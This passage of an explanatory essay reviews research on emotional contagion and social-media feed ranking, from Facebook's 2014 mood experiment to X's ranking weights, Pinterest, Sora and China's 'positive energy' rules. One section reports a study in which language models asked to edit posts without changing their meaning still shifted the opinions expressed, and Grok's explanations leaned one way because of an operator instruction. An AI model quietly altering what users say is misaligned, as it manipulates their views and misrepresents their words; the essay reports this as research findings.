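When the paper appeared in June 2014, many users were angry to learn that Facebook had deliberately made some people's feeds gloomier. Kramer and colleagues had written that the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, and that users had given informed consent by accepting the policy when they joined. Critics, including the law professor James Grimmelmann, replied that accepting general terms is not informed consent, because it doesn't tell people about a particular study or let them refuse to take part. *Forbes* reported that the policy did not mention research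 until May 2012, four months after the experiment.

The experiment also began without any independent ethics board weighing its risks. Two of the three researchers had been at Cornell University, whose ethics board decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule, the American rules on research with human subjects.

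In July the journal, *PNAS*, published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* by its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma (2014). Verma noted that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule and that the editors had thought it appropriate to publish the paper. But he called it a matter of concern that Facebook's practices may have been "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent" and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

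Kramer apologised in a Facebook post for how the paper described the research and for the anxiety it caused. He wrote that the team wanted to investigate the worry that friends' happy posts make people feel bad, and was also concerned that negative posts might drive people away from Facebook. He pointed out that the effect was about one emotional word per thousand, and conceded that the benefits of the research may not have justified the anxiety.

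Others defended the experiment itself. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer, supported by more than 30 colleagues, warned in *Nature* that condemning it would encourage companies to run such trials in secret. Meyer has also argued that people object to comparing two policies even when they would accept either one without a trial. Facebook could have shown everyone fewer positive posts, and few people would have noticed. Instead, it tested the change on a small share of users for a week and published the result, which let outsiders find out what such a change does.

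That is a good argument for testing and publishing, but it doesn't explain why Facebook couldn't have asked the users. Although notifying everyone might have changed how they posted, Facebook could have invited volunteers to take part in unspecified experiments, or told the participants afterwards. The defenders have a stronger case on harm, since the average effect was tiny. But nobody knew that beforehand, and the researchers reported no check on users who might be at risk.

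Coviello's rainfall study also analysed people's posts without asking them, but it caused much less controversy. An ethics board at the University of California, San Diego, had approved it and waived the need for consent, and the researchers only observed what users did.

### Later evidence

No platform seems to have published a direct repeat of the experiment, and the reaction in 2014 gave companies little reason to try. For *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (2015), Ferrara and Yang observed Twitter users for a week without changing what they saw, citing ethical concerns about experiments that do. Users tended to post positive tweets after seeing slightly more positive content than usual, and negative tweets after seeing slightly more negative content. Ferrara and Yang compared this with a model of what would happen without contagion, but events can still make such a comparison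 misleading. When a football team loses, its supporters read gloomy tweets and then write their own, even if the tweets they read had no effect on them.

In a 2019 study of YouTube, Rosenbusch, Evans and Zeelenberg tried to separate contagion from homophily by comparing videos from the same person. If a video is more cheerful than usual for its maker, and its comments are more cheerful too, the kind of audience that person attracts can't fully explain the difference. They found signs of both contagion and homophily. Commenters may still have been responding to the topic, though, for example by congratulating the person on good news.

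Other results go against simple contagion. In a 2018 experiment by de Vries and colleagues, people looked at strangers' happy Instagram posts and then reported how they felt. Those who rarely compared themselves with others tended to feel better, while those who often did tended to feel worse. Later experiments that reordered people's feeds and asked them how they felt provide better evidence about mood than word counts do.

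### How small shifts compound

A small change can grow if each person passes part of it on. Suppose a person's mood moves by a fraction k of any change in their friends' average mood. A change of 1 unit across a network then leads to a further change of k, which leads to another of k², and so on:

total change = direct change × (1 + k + k² + …) = direct change / (1 − k)

Contagion adds about 5% to the direct change if k is 0.05, and doubles it if k is 0.5. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, which is another reason to doubt Coviello's figure of 1.75.

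The Facebook experiment suggests a much smaller k, at least for words. If the chances of a post being withheld were spread evenly between 10% and 90%, the average user in the first group would have lost half the positive posts on each visit. The positive share of the feed would then have fallen by a third, from 47% to about 31%. The group's own use of positive words fell by only 2 or 3%, which puts k below 0.1.

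Software that edits messages can have a larger effect, because its influence is repeated with every post. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues studied this for opinions, not moods, in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026). They asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 disputed topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinion expressed, for example in favour of feminism and against atheism.

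To see what such shifts could do, they extended a standard model of how opinions form. In each round, people mix the opinion they started with and the average of what they read from their neighbours:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average edited opinion of neighbours

Here λ is stubbornness, from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, the software pulls each message slightly towards its own neutral point, ν:

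edited opinion = m × original opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Suppose everyone starts at 0.40 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), ν is 0.60, m is 0.9 and λ is 0.3. The software changes the first message from 0.40 to 0.42, a shift that few writers would notice. People's opinions move to 0.414 after one round of reading each other's edited posts, 0.423 after two and 0.428 after three, and they settle at about 0.438. The final shift of 0.038 is nearly twice the original edit.

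If everyone is equally stubborn and the influence that people exert and receive balances out, the final shift in average opinion equals the average one-off edit multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With m at 0.9, this gives:

| Stubbornness (λ) | Final shift as a multiple of the one-off edit |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 |

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, basing the edits on what one of the language models had done. When 60% of users had their posts edited, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This was the most extreme combination of settings they tried, and the people were simulated, so the result shows what could happen rather than what has happened on any platform.

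An operator can also influence the direction of the bias. The platform X has a button that asks its language model, Grok, to explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated this feature and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported the writer's side more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice. The researchers traced the imbalance to one line in X's instructions telling Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. Without that line, the bias was no longer significant.

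A writing tool could just as easily be told to make every post more cheerful, but the model suggests that moods would compound less than opinions on a feed. For mood, stubbornness would be the pull of everything else in a person's day, such as sleep, work and the weather. If k is below 0.1, as the Facebook experiment suggests, λ is above 0.9, and the network shrinks the tool's push to a tenth of its size or less.

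Moods may compound more when people are face to face. Barsade's participants rated the pleasant actor 2.7 points more pleasant than the unpleasant one on a nine-point scale. After half an hour with a single stranger, their own moods differed by 0.67 points, about a quarter as much. If a whole room of people passes on feelings at least that strongly, a manager who cheers up a few of them could noticeably change the mood of the rest.

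## How feed ranking changes what people feel

Ranking a feed by engagement can change people's feelings as a side effect. The effect depends on which reactions the software predicts and how much each one counts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes the ranking software that Twitter (now X) used in April 2023, which predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and staying on a post for at least two minutes.

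### The ranking score

The software combines its predictions into a score for each post and user:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

P(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this post, and the weight w₁ sets how much a like counts. The probabilities come from data on past behaviour, but the company chooses the weights.

The formula has no term for feelings, which affect the score only by changing the probabilities of different actions. A reader who enjoys a post may like it and scroll on, while an angry reader may stop to argue. The formula counts "How lovely!" and "You should be ashamed" equally, since both are replies.

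The weight on replies therefore matters a lot. Twitter's published code weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). The table compares two invented posts using only likes and replies.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a reply counts as 1 like | Score if a reply counts as 27 likes |
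|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo of a new puppy | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| A stranger's insult to the user's political party | 4% | 4% | 0.08 | 1.12 |

The user is five times as likely to like the photo as the insult, but four times as likely to reply to the insult as to the photo. The feed ranks the insult above the photo once a reply counts for more than about 5.3 likes.

Negative weights can reverse this. Mick, an X user who read the platform's public code in early December 2026, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for a predicted "not interested", so one "not interested" cancels about 79 likes. If the user has a 1% chance of marking the insult "not interested" and no chance of doing so for the photo, the insult's score falls from 1.12 to 0.33 and it ranks below the photo. But this protects only people who tend to use the button, so someone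 who always argues and never presses it will keep getting insults.

### Feelings about individual posts

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users to test how ranked posts make people feel. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that engagement ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Participants read both sets mixed together in random order. For each post, they rated how happy, angry, sad and anxious the author seemed and how the post made them feel.

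The ranked posts made people angrier by 0.27 standard deviations, more anxious by 0.12 and sadder by 0.09, but also happier by 0.12. For political posts alone, anger rose by 0.37. Milli and colleagues had predicted that ranked posts would make people happier and less angry, sad and anxious, because platforms test whether their ranking keeps users coming back. This was the only one of their five main predictions that failed.

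A platform that measured only valence might miss much of this effect, because extra happiness partly offsets extra anger in an average. Ranked posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, but readers' extra anger is not necessarily contagion, since a reader may be angry at an author instead of sharing the author's anger.

The participants rated their reactions to particular posts, so the study measured emotions, not moods. They also had to consider every post, whereas someone scrolling a feed might barely glance at most. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole, and the study took place shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, so the figures may not apply to other users or to X today.

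In Twitter's own tests, people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Defenders of engagement ranking argue that such behavior shows it gives people what they want. Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each post, whether they wanted to see others like it. Participants slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. The defenders' argument is weaker for political posts, because participants liked the ranked ones less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations.

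When Milli and colleagues reordered the same posts by these answers, the top ten posts expressed and caused less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. The top ten also included fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. Insults to the reader's own side became rarer, while insults to the other side stayed about as common. A feed that makes people feel better may therefore be more one-sided.

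Platforms can include users' stated preferences in the ranking formula by adding a term for the predicted answer to "Do you want to see posts like this?" Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms already use such predictions and that they can help retain users. But people answer surveys much less often than they click, so their answers are harder to predict than their clicks.

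An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network, compared an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one and suggests that these patterns also occur outside Twitter. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the 2024 American election and nearly 80% after it. Users also came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party. The researchers tried another feed that gave less space to extreme users, and Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* reports that it reduced divisive content and made people enjoy the platform more.

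### Adding and removing hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed people's feeds in real time. In summer 2024, 1,256 American X users agreed to install a browser extension that could reorder For You, X's ranked feed. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants saw before the changes began.

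The researchers ran two experiments in parallel, each with a control group whose feed was unchanged. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Both experiments had three days of normal use, then seven days of changes. From time to time, people rated how they felt from 0 to 100 in a short survey that appeared in the feed.

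| Feed | Change in anger | 95% interval | Change in sadness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −5.05 | −7.68 to −2.42 | −3.68 | −6.42 to −0.94 |
| More hostile posts | +5.13 | +2.05 to +8.22 | +4.38 | +1.00 to +7.76 |

Neither change significantly affected how calm or excited people felt. The study does not give the standard deviation of the ratings. If it was 25 points, a 5-point effect would be a Cohen's d of 0.2, about the same as the average effect of music on shoppers' pleasure.

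The two effects on anger are almost equal, which is odd because one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its controls and the other only 23% more. The position of the surveys probably explains this. When the extension removed hostile posts, it placed the survey where one of them would have been, while the control group saw the survey just after a hostile post. When it added hostile posts, the survey came just after an added one, while the control group saw the survey without the added post. Both comparisons therefore mostly measure how people feel just after scrolling past a hostile post. The effect on average feelings over a whole session could be smaller.

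The day after the experiment, participants rated, from "never" to "all the time", how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media during the previous week. The treated and control groups' answers did not differ significantly. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the effects were probably short-lived. But the question was about the week of the experiment, so it didn't test whether anger lingered afterwards. Participants may have been slightly angrier several times that week and not remembered it.

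On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in Americans' attitudes towards the other party.

The emotion figures above come from the 2024 preprint. The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), also reports changes in negative emotions measured in the feed but not in those measured after the experiment. The preprint reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, so a platform might be able to reduce users' anger this way without losing much of their attention.

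About three quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X. This makes it less likely that they adjusted their answers to please the researchers. It also means somebody can change how angry a feed makes people without most of them noticing.

The experiment compared altered feeds with X's existing feed, so it can't show whether X's ranking makes people angrier than an unranked feed would. Milli and colleagues' study is better evidence on that question.

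### Replies, values and X's response

Epstein and colleagues examined why X's ranking promotes posts that people say they don't want. In September and October 2024 they asked 715 American users how important 19 values were to them, including caring, tradition and personal security. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, and checked which of these posts X promoted to the For You feed.

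People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 between their own values and those in the posts. But the values that X's ranking promoted correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

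Epstein and colleagues think replies may be responsible. People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but their replies showed almost no such pattern, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that conflicted with their values. Only 6.8% of the actions were replies. But if a reply counts as 27 likes and every other action as one, replies make up about two thirds of the total weight, so a few arguments could affect a person's feed more than all their likes.

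The evidence for this explanation is thin. The data on individual behaviour cover 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the finding when it says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts made up 93% of the actions, and most of them were for content users agreed with.

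The study also measured values rather than feelings. A post praising tradition may conflict with a reader's values without upsetting them, and a post about animal cruelty may infuriate a reader because they share the author's values.

X did not answer a request for comment from the news site 404 Media, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied publicly. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier confirmed that the ranking had once favoured replies but said this was "no longer true". Bier wrote that predicted replies had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger, and that the team had known this. In July 2026, the team made predicted replies count 15 times as much if the post came from a friend. Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but gave no data that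 outsiders could check.

The change would work in the invented example. If a reply to a stranger counts as one like and a reply to a friend as 15, the puppy scores 0.35 and the insult 0.08.

X has kept adjusting the formula since then. According to Mick, it changed the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December. X also introduced a label for posts that seem designed to attract replies. According to its code, predicted replies don't count toward the score of a post with this label, but Mick could not confirm from the public code that this rule was already in force.

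### Longer experiments

People could feel angry at a few posts a day without being generally less happy. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, although they mainly studied politics. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to the ranked or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

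Switching on X's feed ranking increased people's use of the platform by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no significant effect on either. Neither change significantly affected hostility between the parties.

Gauthier and colleagues measured general wellbeing, such as satisfaction with life, but did not report momentary emotions such as anger. Wellbeing fell by 0.03 standard deviations when people switched the algorithm on and by 0.01 when they switched it off, and neither change was statistically significant. The margin of error for switching it on makes a fall of much more than 0.1 standard deviations unlikely. So X's ranking probably did not make its average user much less satisfied with life over seven weeks, though it could have affected a few people more.

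The largest experiments on ranking also found little effect. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for up to three months. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, people used the platforms less and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Other experiments in the same project, which removed reshared posts or showed people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, also found no detectable effects on attitudes.

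An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said that Piccardi and colleagues' results appear to contradict the Meta study, but the two studies changed different things. The Meta study's chronological feed still included hostile posts from accounts the user followed, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts lower in the feed regardless of who wrote them.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest another reason why switching off a ranked feed may do little. People who switched to X's algorithm began following more conservative activists. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Someone who has used a ranked feed for years probably follows many accounts because the ranking showed them, and going back to chronological order doesn't change whom they follow. This also affects Milli and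 colleagues' comparison, since their chronological baseline came from accounts people may have found through the ranking.

The Meta experiments on ranking focused on politics, so they provide little evidence about mood. In another part of the project, Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election, and compared them with people who left for only one week. The longer break improved a combined measure of happiness, anxiety and depression by about 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. If giving up the whole platform changes the average user's mood so little, reordering the posts is unlikely to change it much more. Particular users, or people on a more hostile platform, could still react more strongly.

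### What ranking teaches people to post

Ranking also affects what people write. If an angry post reaches many more readers than usual, its author gets more likes and replies and may write another. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Those who had received more likes and reposts for expressing outrage tended to express more of it later. The researchers found the same kind of learning in experiments on a simulated platform where they controlled the feedback.

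Organisations can deliberately learn what a ranking formula rewards. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal Facebook documents about a change to the site's formula. A Polish political party's social media team had told the company that it raised the share of its posts that were negative from about half to 80% because of the change. Individuals study these formulas too. Mick summarises X's code largely as advice for people who want a bigger audience, and warns that posts that fish for replies may now lose points. If the new rules work, people should learn to write fewer such posts.

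Feed ranking can also change what people write. Suppose 10% of posts are angry, and ranking gives each angry post twice the exposure of any other post. Writers notice that anger attracts readers, and the angry share of posts rises to 15%. Most experiments miss this effect because they change the feeds of a few users while everyone else keeps writing for the ranked feed.

| | Angry share of a chronological feed | Angry share of a ranked feed |
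|---|---|---|
| Before writers adapt | 10% | 18% |
| After writers adapt | 15% | 26% |

An experiment that now moves some users to a chronological feed will find that ranking raises the share of angry posts from 15% to 26%, or 11 percentage points. The full effect is 16 points, because only 10% of posts would be angry if no one's feed were ranked. Milli and colleagues raise this problem for their own study and for Meta's.

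The effect could also be pleasant. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from entertainment accounts made up 52% of X's ranked feed but only 42% of the chronological one, so some writers may learn to be funnier. Nobody has measured how much this learning changes readers' moods. To find out, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities at once, so that writers and readers adapted together, and ask people how they felt over several months.

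### How long the effects last, and who intended them

Reported effects on feelings get smaller as the period in question gets longer.

| Study | What people reported | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Feelings about each post, right after reading it | Anger up by 0.27 standard deviations with engagement ranking |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Feelings while scrolling | Anger up or down by about 5 points out of 100 |
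| Piccardi and colleagues | Emotions remembered from the past week | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | General wellbeing after seven weeks | No significant change |

Feelings that fade quickly would produce this pattern. But the studies also differed in their questions and in how they changed the feed, so they can't show how fast the feelings fade. None of them measured feelings in the hours after someone closes the app, when an emotion about a post could turn into a mood. A person who reads an insult at breakfast may have forgotten it by the time they get to work, or may be short with colleagues all morning without knowing why. Researchers could test this by reranking people's feeds and sending questions to their phones at random times of day.

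In the experiments, researchers changed the feeds deliberately and with participants' consent, which Facebook did not get when it changed feeds in 2012. There is no comparable evidence that X intended to make its users angry, and its formula could have that effect even if no one intended it.

Intent becomes harder to deny once a company knows what its ranking does. According to Bier, the team at X knew that replying angrily to posts made the feed show people more of what had angered them, and eventually changed the ranking weights. Bier did not say when the team found out, so nobody outside X can tell how long the company knowingly kept the old weights.

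## Platforms and governments that set out to change the public mood

Some platforms and governments openly say they want to change how a large audience feels. Their motives range from selling advertising to raising a country's birth rate, and they have published little evidence that anyone's mood changed.

### Pinterest and positivity

Pinterest is a site where people collect pictures of things such as recipes, clothes and furniture. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, says in McKinsey's *Beyond the click* (2025) that he wanted to prove that a company could "tune the AI for positivity" instead of relying on "engagement via enragement".

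To do this, Pinterest stopped ranking by viewing time and gave more weight to signs of what people want to see, such as saving a picture. The site had been moving towards an endless feed of short videos, Ready explains in Marketplace's *Pinterest CEO wants to build a more positive version of social media*. He compares viewing time to drivers slowing down for a car accident. Ready thinks most of those drivers would say no if someone offered to show them another, Marioni reports in *The decision that tanked Pinterest’s stock* (2025).

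People save pictures deliberately, but a save is weak evidence of mood, since people also save funeral readings and lists of symptoms. Pinterest's *A better internet is possible* argues that emotional wellbeing has to be a "real, measurable result" for the whole industry. The results Ready gave Marioni were about business: more than 570 million users, over 40% of them from Generation Z. Even these can't be credited to the ranking alone, because Pinterest also made under-16s' accounts private in 2023. Ready also says people already saw the site as a more positive place before he made positivity its purpose.

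Social Media Today describes one experiment on wellbeing that Pinterest has promoted. Students spent ten minutes a day for two weeks either looking for inspiration on Pinterest or solving online jigsaw puzzles. As exams approached, stress and burnout rose less in the Pinterest group. This suggests the site can be a pleasant break, but the experiment didn't compare its new ranking with the old one. To test whether the new ranking makes people feel better, both groups would have to use Pinterest, each with a different ranking.

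Such a trial might not detect an effect. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on the workshop of platform experts that Milli and colleagues cite. It concludes that ranking changes can alter how often people report experiences such as harassment, but seldom affect wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect. Two of the paper's ten authors work at Pinterest.

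Pinterest also has a commercial reason to want cheerful users, and Ready told Marioni that there is "a good business in positivity". Fast Company Middle East cites research suggesting that people in a good mood are more likely to see the value of a purchase. EMARKETER's *Pinterest positions itself as a ‘positive platform’ as study finds positivity pays* describes a study in which advertisements on "positive" platforms were up to 94% better at making people want to buy, although the study did not name those platforms.

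### X and regretted time

In January 2025 Elon Musk announced that X would change its ranking to promote more informative and entertaining posts. He said that "too much negativity is being pushed that technically grows user time" (Social Media Today, 2025). He wanted to maximise "unregretted user-seconds" instead, meaning time people do not later regret spending.

The two goals can favour different feeds, as in this invented example:

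| Feed | Minutes per day | Share regretted | Unregretted minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More arguments | 40 | 30% | 28.0 |
| Fewer arguments | 32 | 10% | 28.8 |

A company would pick the first feed if it counted all minutes, and the second if it counted only unregretted ones. To use the measure, X would have to ask people what they regretted, and it does not seem to have published any such survey. Regret is also different from a bad mood. Someone may be glad they read sad news about a flood in their home town, yet regret two happy hours of cat videos.

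Some conservative users objected to the plan. The commentator Candace Owens called it a "beautiful euphemism for the censorship of ideas", according to The Mary Sue's *Elon Musk plans to alter X algorithm over ‘too much negativity’*. Owens had a point, because a rule against negativity would affect some opinions more than others. Someone who thinks the country is in serious trouble, for example, can't easily say so in an entertaining way.

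A year later, X's ranking still relied on engagement. In January 2026 xAI, which then owned X, said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and that a model based on Grok would use each user's engagement history to determine what was relevant, according to LexisNexis. That history includes arguments users regret joining. In June 2026 Musk and Bier again said the ranking needed a rethink, according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026). The change to replies followed in July, but the only result Bier reported for it concerned ragebait rather than how users felt.

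### Facebook's "bad for the world" tests

Facebook had announced a wellbeing goal much earlier, in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg said the News Feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful" interaction between people, because research had linked such interaction to wellbeing. But the new formula gave a lot of weight to comments and reshares. The change led a Polish party to make most of its posts negative. Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, but the episode shows that a company can aim at wellbeing and still reward anger if it measures success by counting comments.

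In 2020 Facebook tried asking people directly in a series of internal experiments called "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*).

1. Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Posts that many people had seen were more likely to be rated bad.
2. Engineers trained software to predict which posts users would rate as bad.
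3. They moved those posts down the feed. People saw fewer of them, but also opened Facebook less often.
4. They tried again with a larger set of posts and a weaker demotion. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but use of Facebook did not fall.

Facebook approved the weaker version. In an internal summary, the team called the first results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", meaning the number of times people open Facebook. A company spokesman told Roose and colleagues that Facebook never made a change to the feed solely because of its effect on time spent. Both statements can be true, but sessions clearly mattered here. An internal Facebook plan for demoting other posts lists sessions among its "core growth metrics", to check alongside inflammatory content and misinformation.

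The stronger version might have benefited Facebook if the company had waited. Cunningham and colleagues note that experiments to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. In one longer test, Facebook switched off some of its quality measures, such as the demotion of clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time fell by 0.5% in three weeks, then recovered and rose above that of the comparison group within three months. These cases are only suggestive, because clickbait is not the same as posts that are bad for the world.

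The tests didn't ask how posts made people feel. A post about a massacre may upset readers who think it is good that the world knows, and a funny lie may cheer people up. Psychoftech's *What on social media is bad for the world?* reports that American adults who see content they consider bad for the world say it is about politics more often than any other topic. Software that learns from these answers will therefore tend to demote political posts, including accurate ones.

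Facebook later reduced news and politics more directly. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) analysed more than five million posts from 40 news organisations and found that reactions to news fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to other pages rose. Readers who stopped seeing news had no obvious way to notice, whereas publishers could see their audience shrinking and complain.

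After the 2020 election, Facebook also briefly gave more prominence to news publishers it rated as reliable. Some employees asked to keep this "nicer news feed", but an executive replied that the company had always meant it to be temporary. Roose and colleagues report no measurement of whether users found the feed nicer.

### Sora's promise to make lives better

OpenAI made the most specific promise when it launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, in September 2025. *Sora 2 is here* (OpenAI, 2025) said the company was not optimising for time spent in the feed, and that the app would regularly ask users about their wellbeing and offer to adjust what they saw. Altman wrote in *Sora 2* that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without Sora. He said that otherwise OpenAI would make significant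 changes, and that it would close the service if those failed.

Users could also steer the feed. Altman suggested asking for videos that made them "more relaxed, or more energized", which in effect sets a target for arousal. He said OpenAI would even help people who truly wanted to scroll through bad news and be angry, because it did not want to be paternalistic. But OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists "content glorifying depression" and posts made mainly as engagement bait among the content the company might remove.

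The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI would shut down Sora app* objected that Sora used many of the same features as other platforms, such as heavy personalisation and quick feedback. The feed's ranking signals did include views, likes and comments. But a company can predict likes without trying to maximise viewing time, so these signals alone don't show that OpenAI broke its promise.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Sora passed Altman's test. On 24 March 2026, AP (2026) reported that the company was closing the app, and it became unavailable on 26 April. OpenAI told Engadget that it was closing Sora because it needed to focus and demand for computing power was growing (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). It did not mention wellbeing, and does not appear to have published any results from its polls. The app was six days short of six months old when OpenAI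 announced the closure, so no user could yet have looked back over the full six months.

The test had a flaw in any case. Polling only current users would have missed everyone who left because the app made them miserable. OpenAI could have avoided this by giving access to randomly chosen people on the waiting list, then asking everyone on the original list six months later how they felt.

### China's "positive energy" rules

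China's rules on recommendation software, which took effect in March 2022, require companies to "vigorously disseminate positive energy" (Article 6; DigiChina, *Translation*, 2022). Officials use "positive energy" to mean uplifting content that fits the Communist Party's values. Article 11 requires companies to display content that fits "mainstream value orientations" in prominent places such as front pages, trending searches and pop-up windows. The rules don't define either phrase.

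The same rules give users protections that critics of Western platforms often ask for. Providers may not design algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending, and they must explain how their recommendations work and let people switch them off. A Chinese commentary, CSIS's *规范算法推荐 发展科技法理*, defends the rules as protecting citizens' rights and the public interest. Article 14 also forbids companies to use algorithms to influence public opinion online. Read together, Articles 6 and 14 require companies to steer people in the direction the state approves of and forbid any other steering.

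### The campaign against negative emotions

On 22 September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, began a two-month campaign against the "malicious incitement of negative emotions". Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments* lists the campaign's targets. Many also worry other governments, such as invented disasters, footage of animal abuse, and the publication of people's private details. Others are simply gloomy, such as the view that "hard work is useless" or excessively self-deprecating jokes.

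Chinese officials said they wanted a more civil and rational internet. Kuo reports in *Cheer up, or else. China cracks down on the haters and cynics* that the state broadcaster CCTV accepted that tiredness and anxiety are real feelings that deserve respect, but said nobody should amplify them "for traffic" and called people who do so "emotional predators". The worry is reasonable, since studies of outrage on Twitter suggest that people post more of whatever gets a reaction.

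But the campaign also affected people who were describing real problems. On its first day, platforms banned Zhang Xuefeng, an education influencer with 65 million followers who often talked about how hard it was for graduates to find work. Wang (2025), in *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'*, reports that the authorities gave no reason. Zhang's accounts came back a month later, again without explanation, and in his first livestream after the ban he said that graduates in any subject could find satisfying jobs. Kuo describes action against two bloggers who recommended working less and an influencer who said it made financial sense not to marry. The microblogging site Weibo suspended more than 1,200 accounts for spreading "rumors" about the economy and welfare.

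Wang argues that the criteria are so vague that platforms protect themselves by deleting too much. China Media Project, a research group, asks how anyone will tell ordinary negativity from incitement. Its director, David Bandurski, told Kuo that worsening economic and social prospects were the root cause of the gloom. NTU's *In China, expressing overly negative emotions on social media* (2025) also mentions a worry that young people's mental health may suffer if they can't express their despair.

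The regulator has since applied the same idea to family life. *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (Jiang, 2026) reports that, before the Spring Festival in February 2026, the regulator announced a monthlong campaign whose targets included content amplifying "marriage fears" and "childbearing anxiety". Dawn points out that the government wants people to have more children, so improving the public mood is at least partly a way to raise the birth rate.

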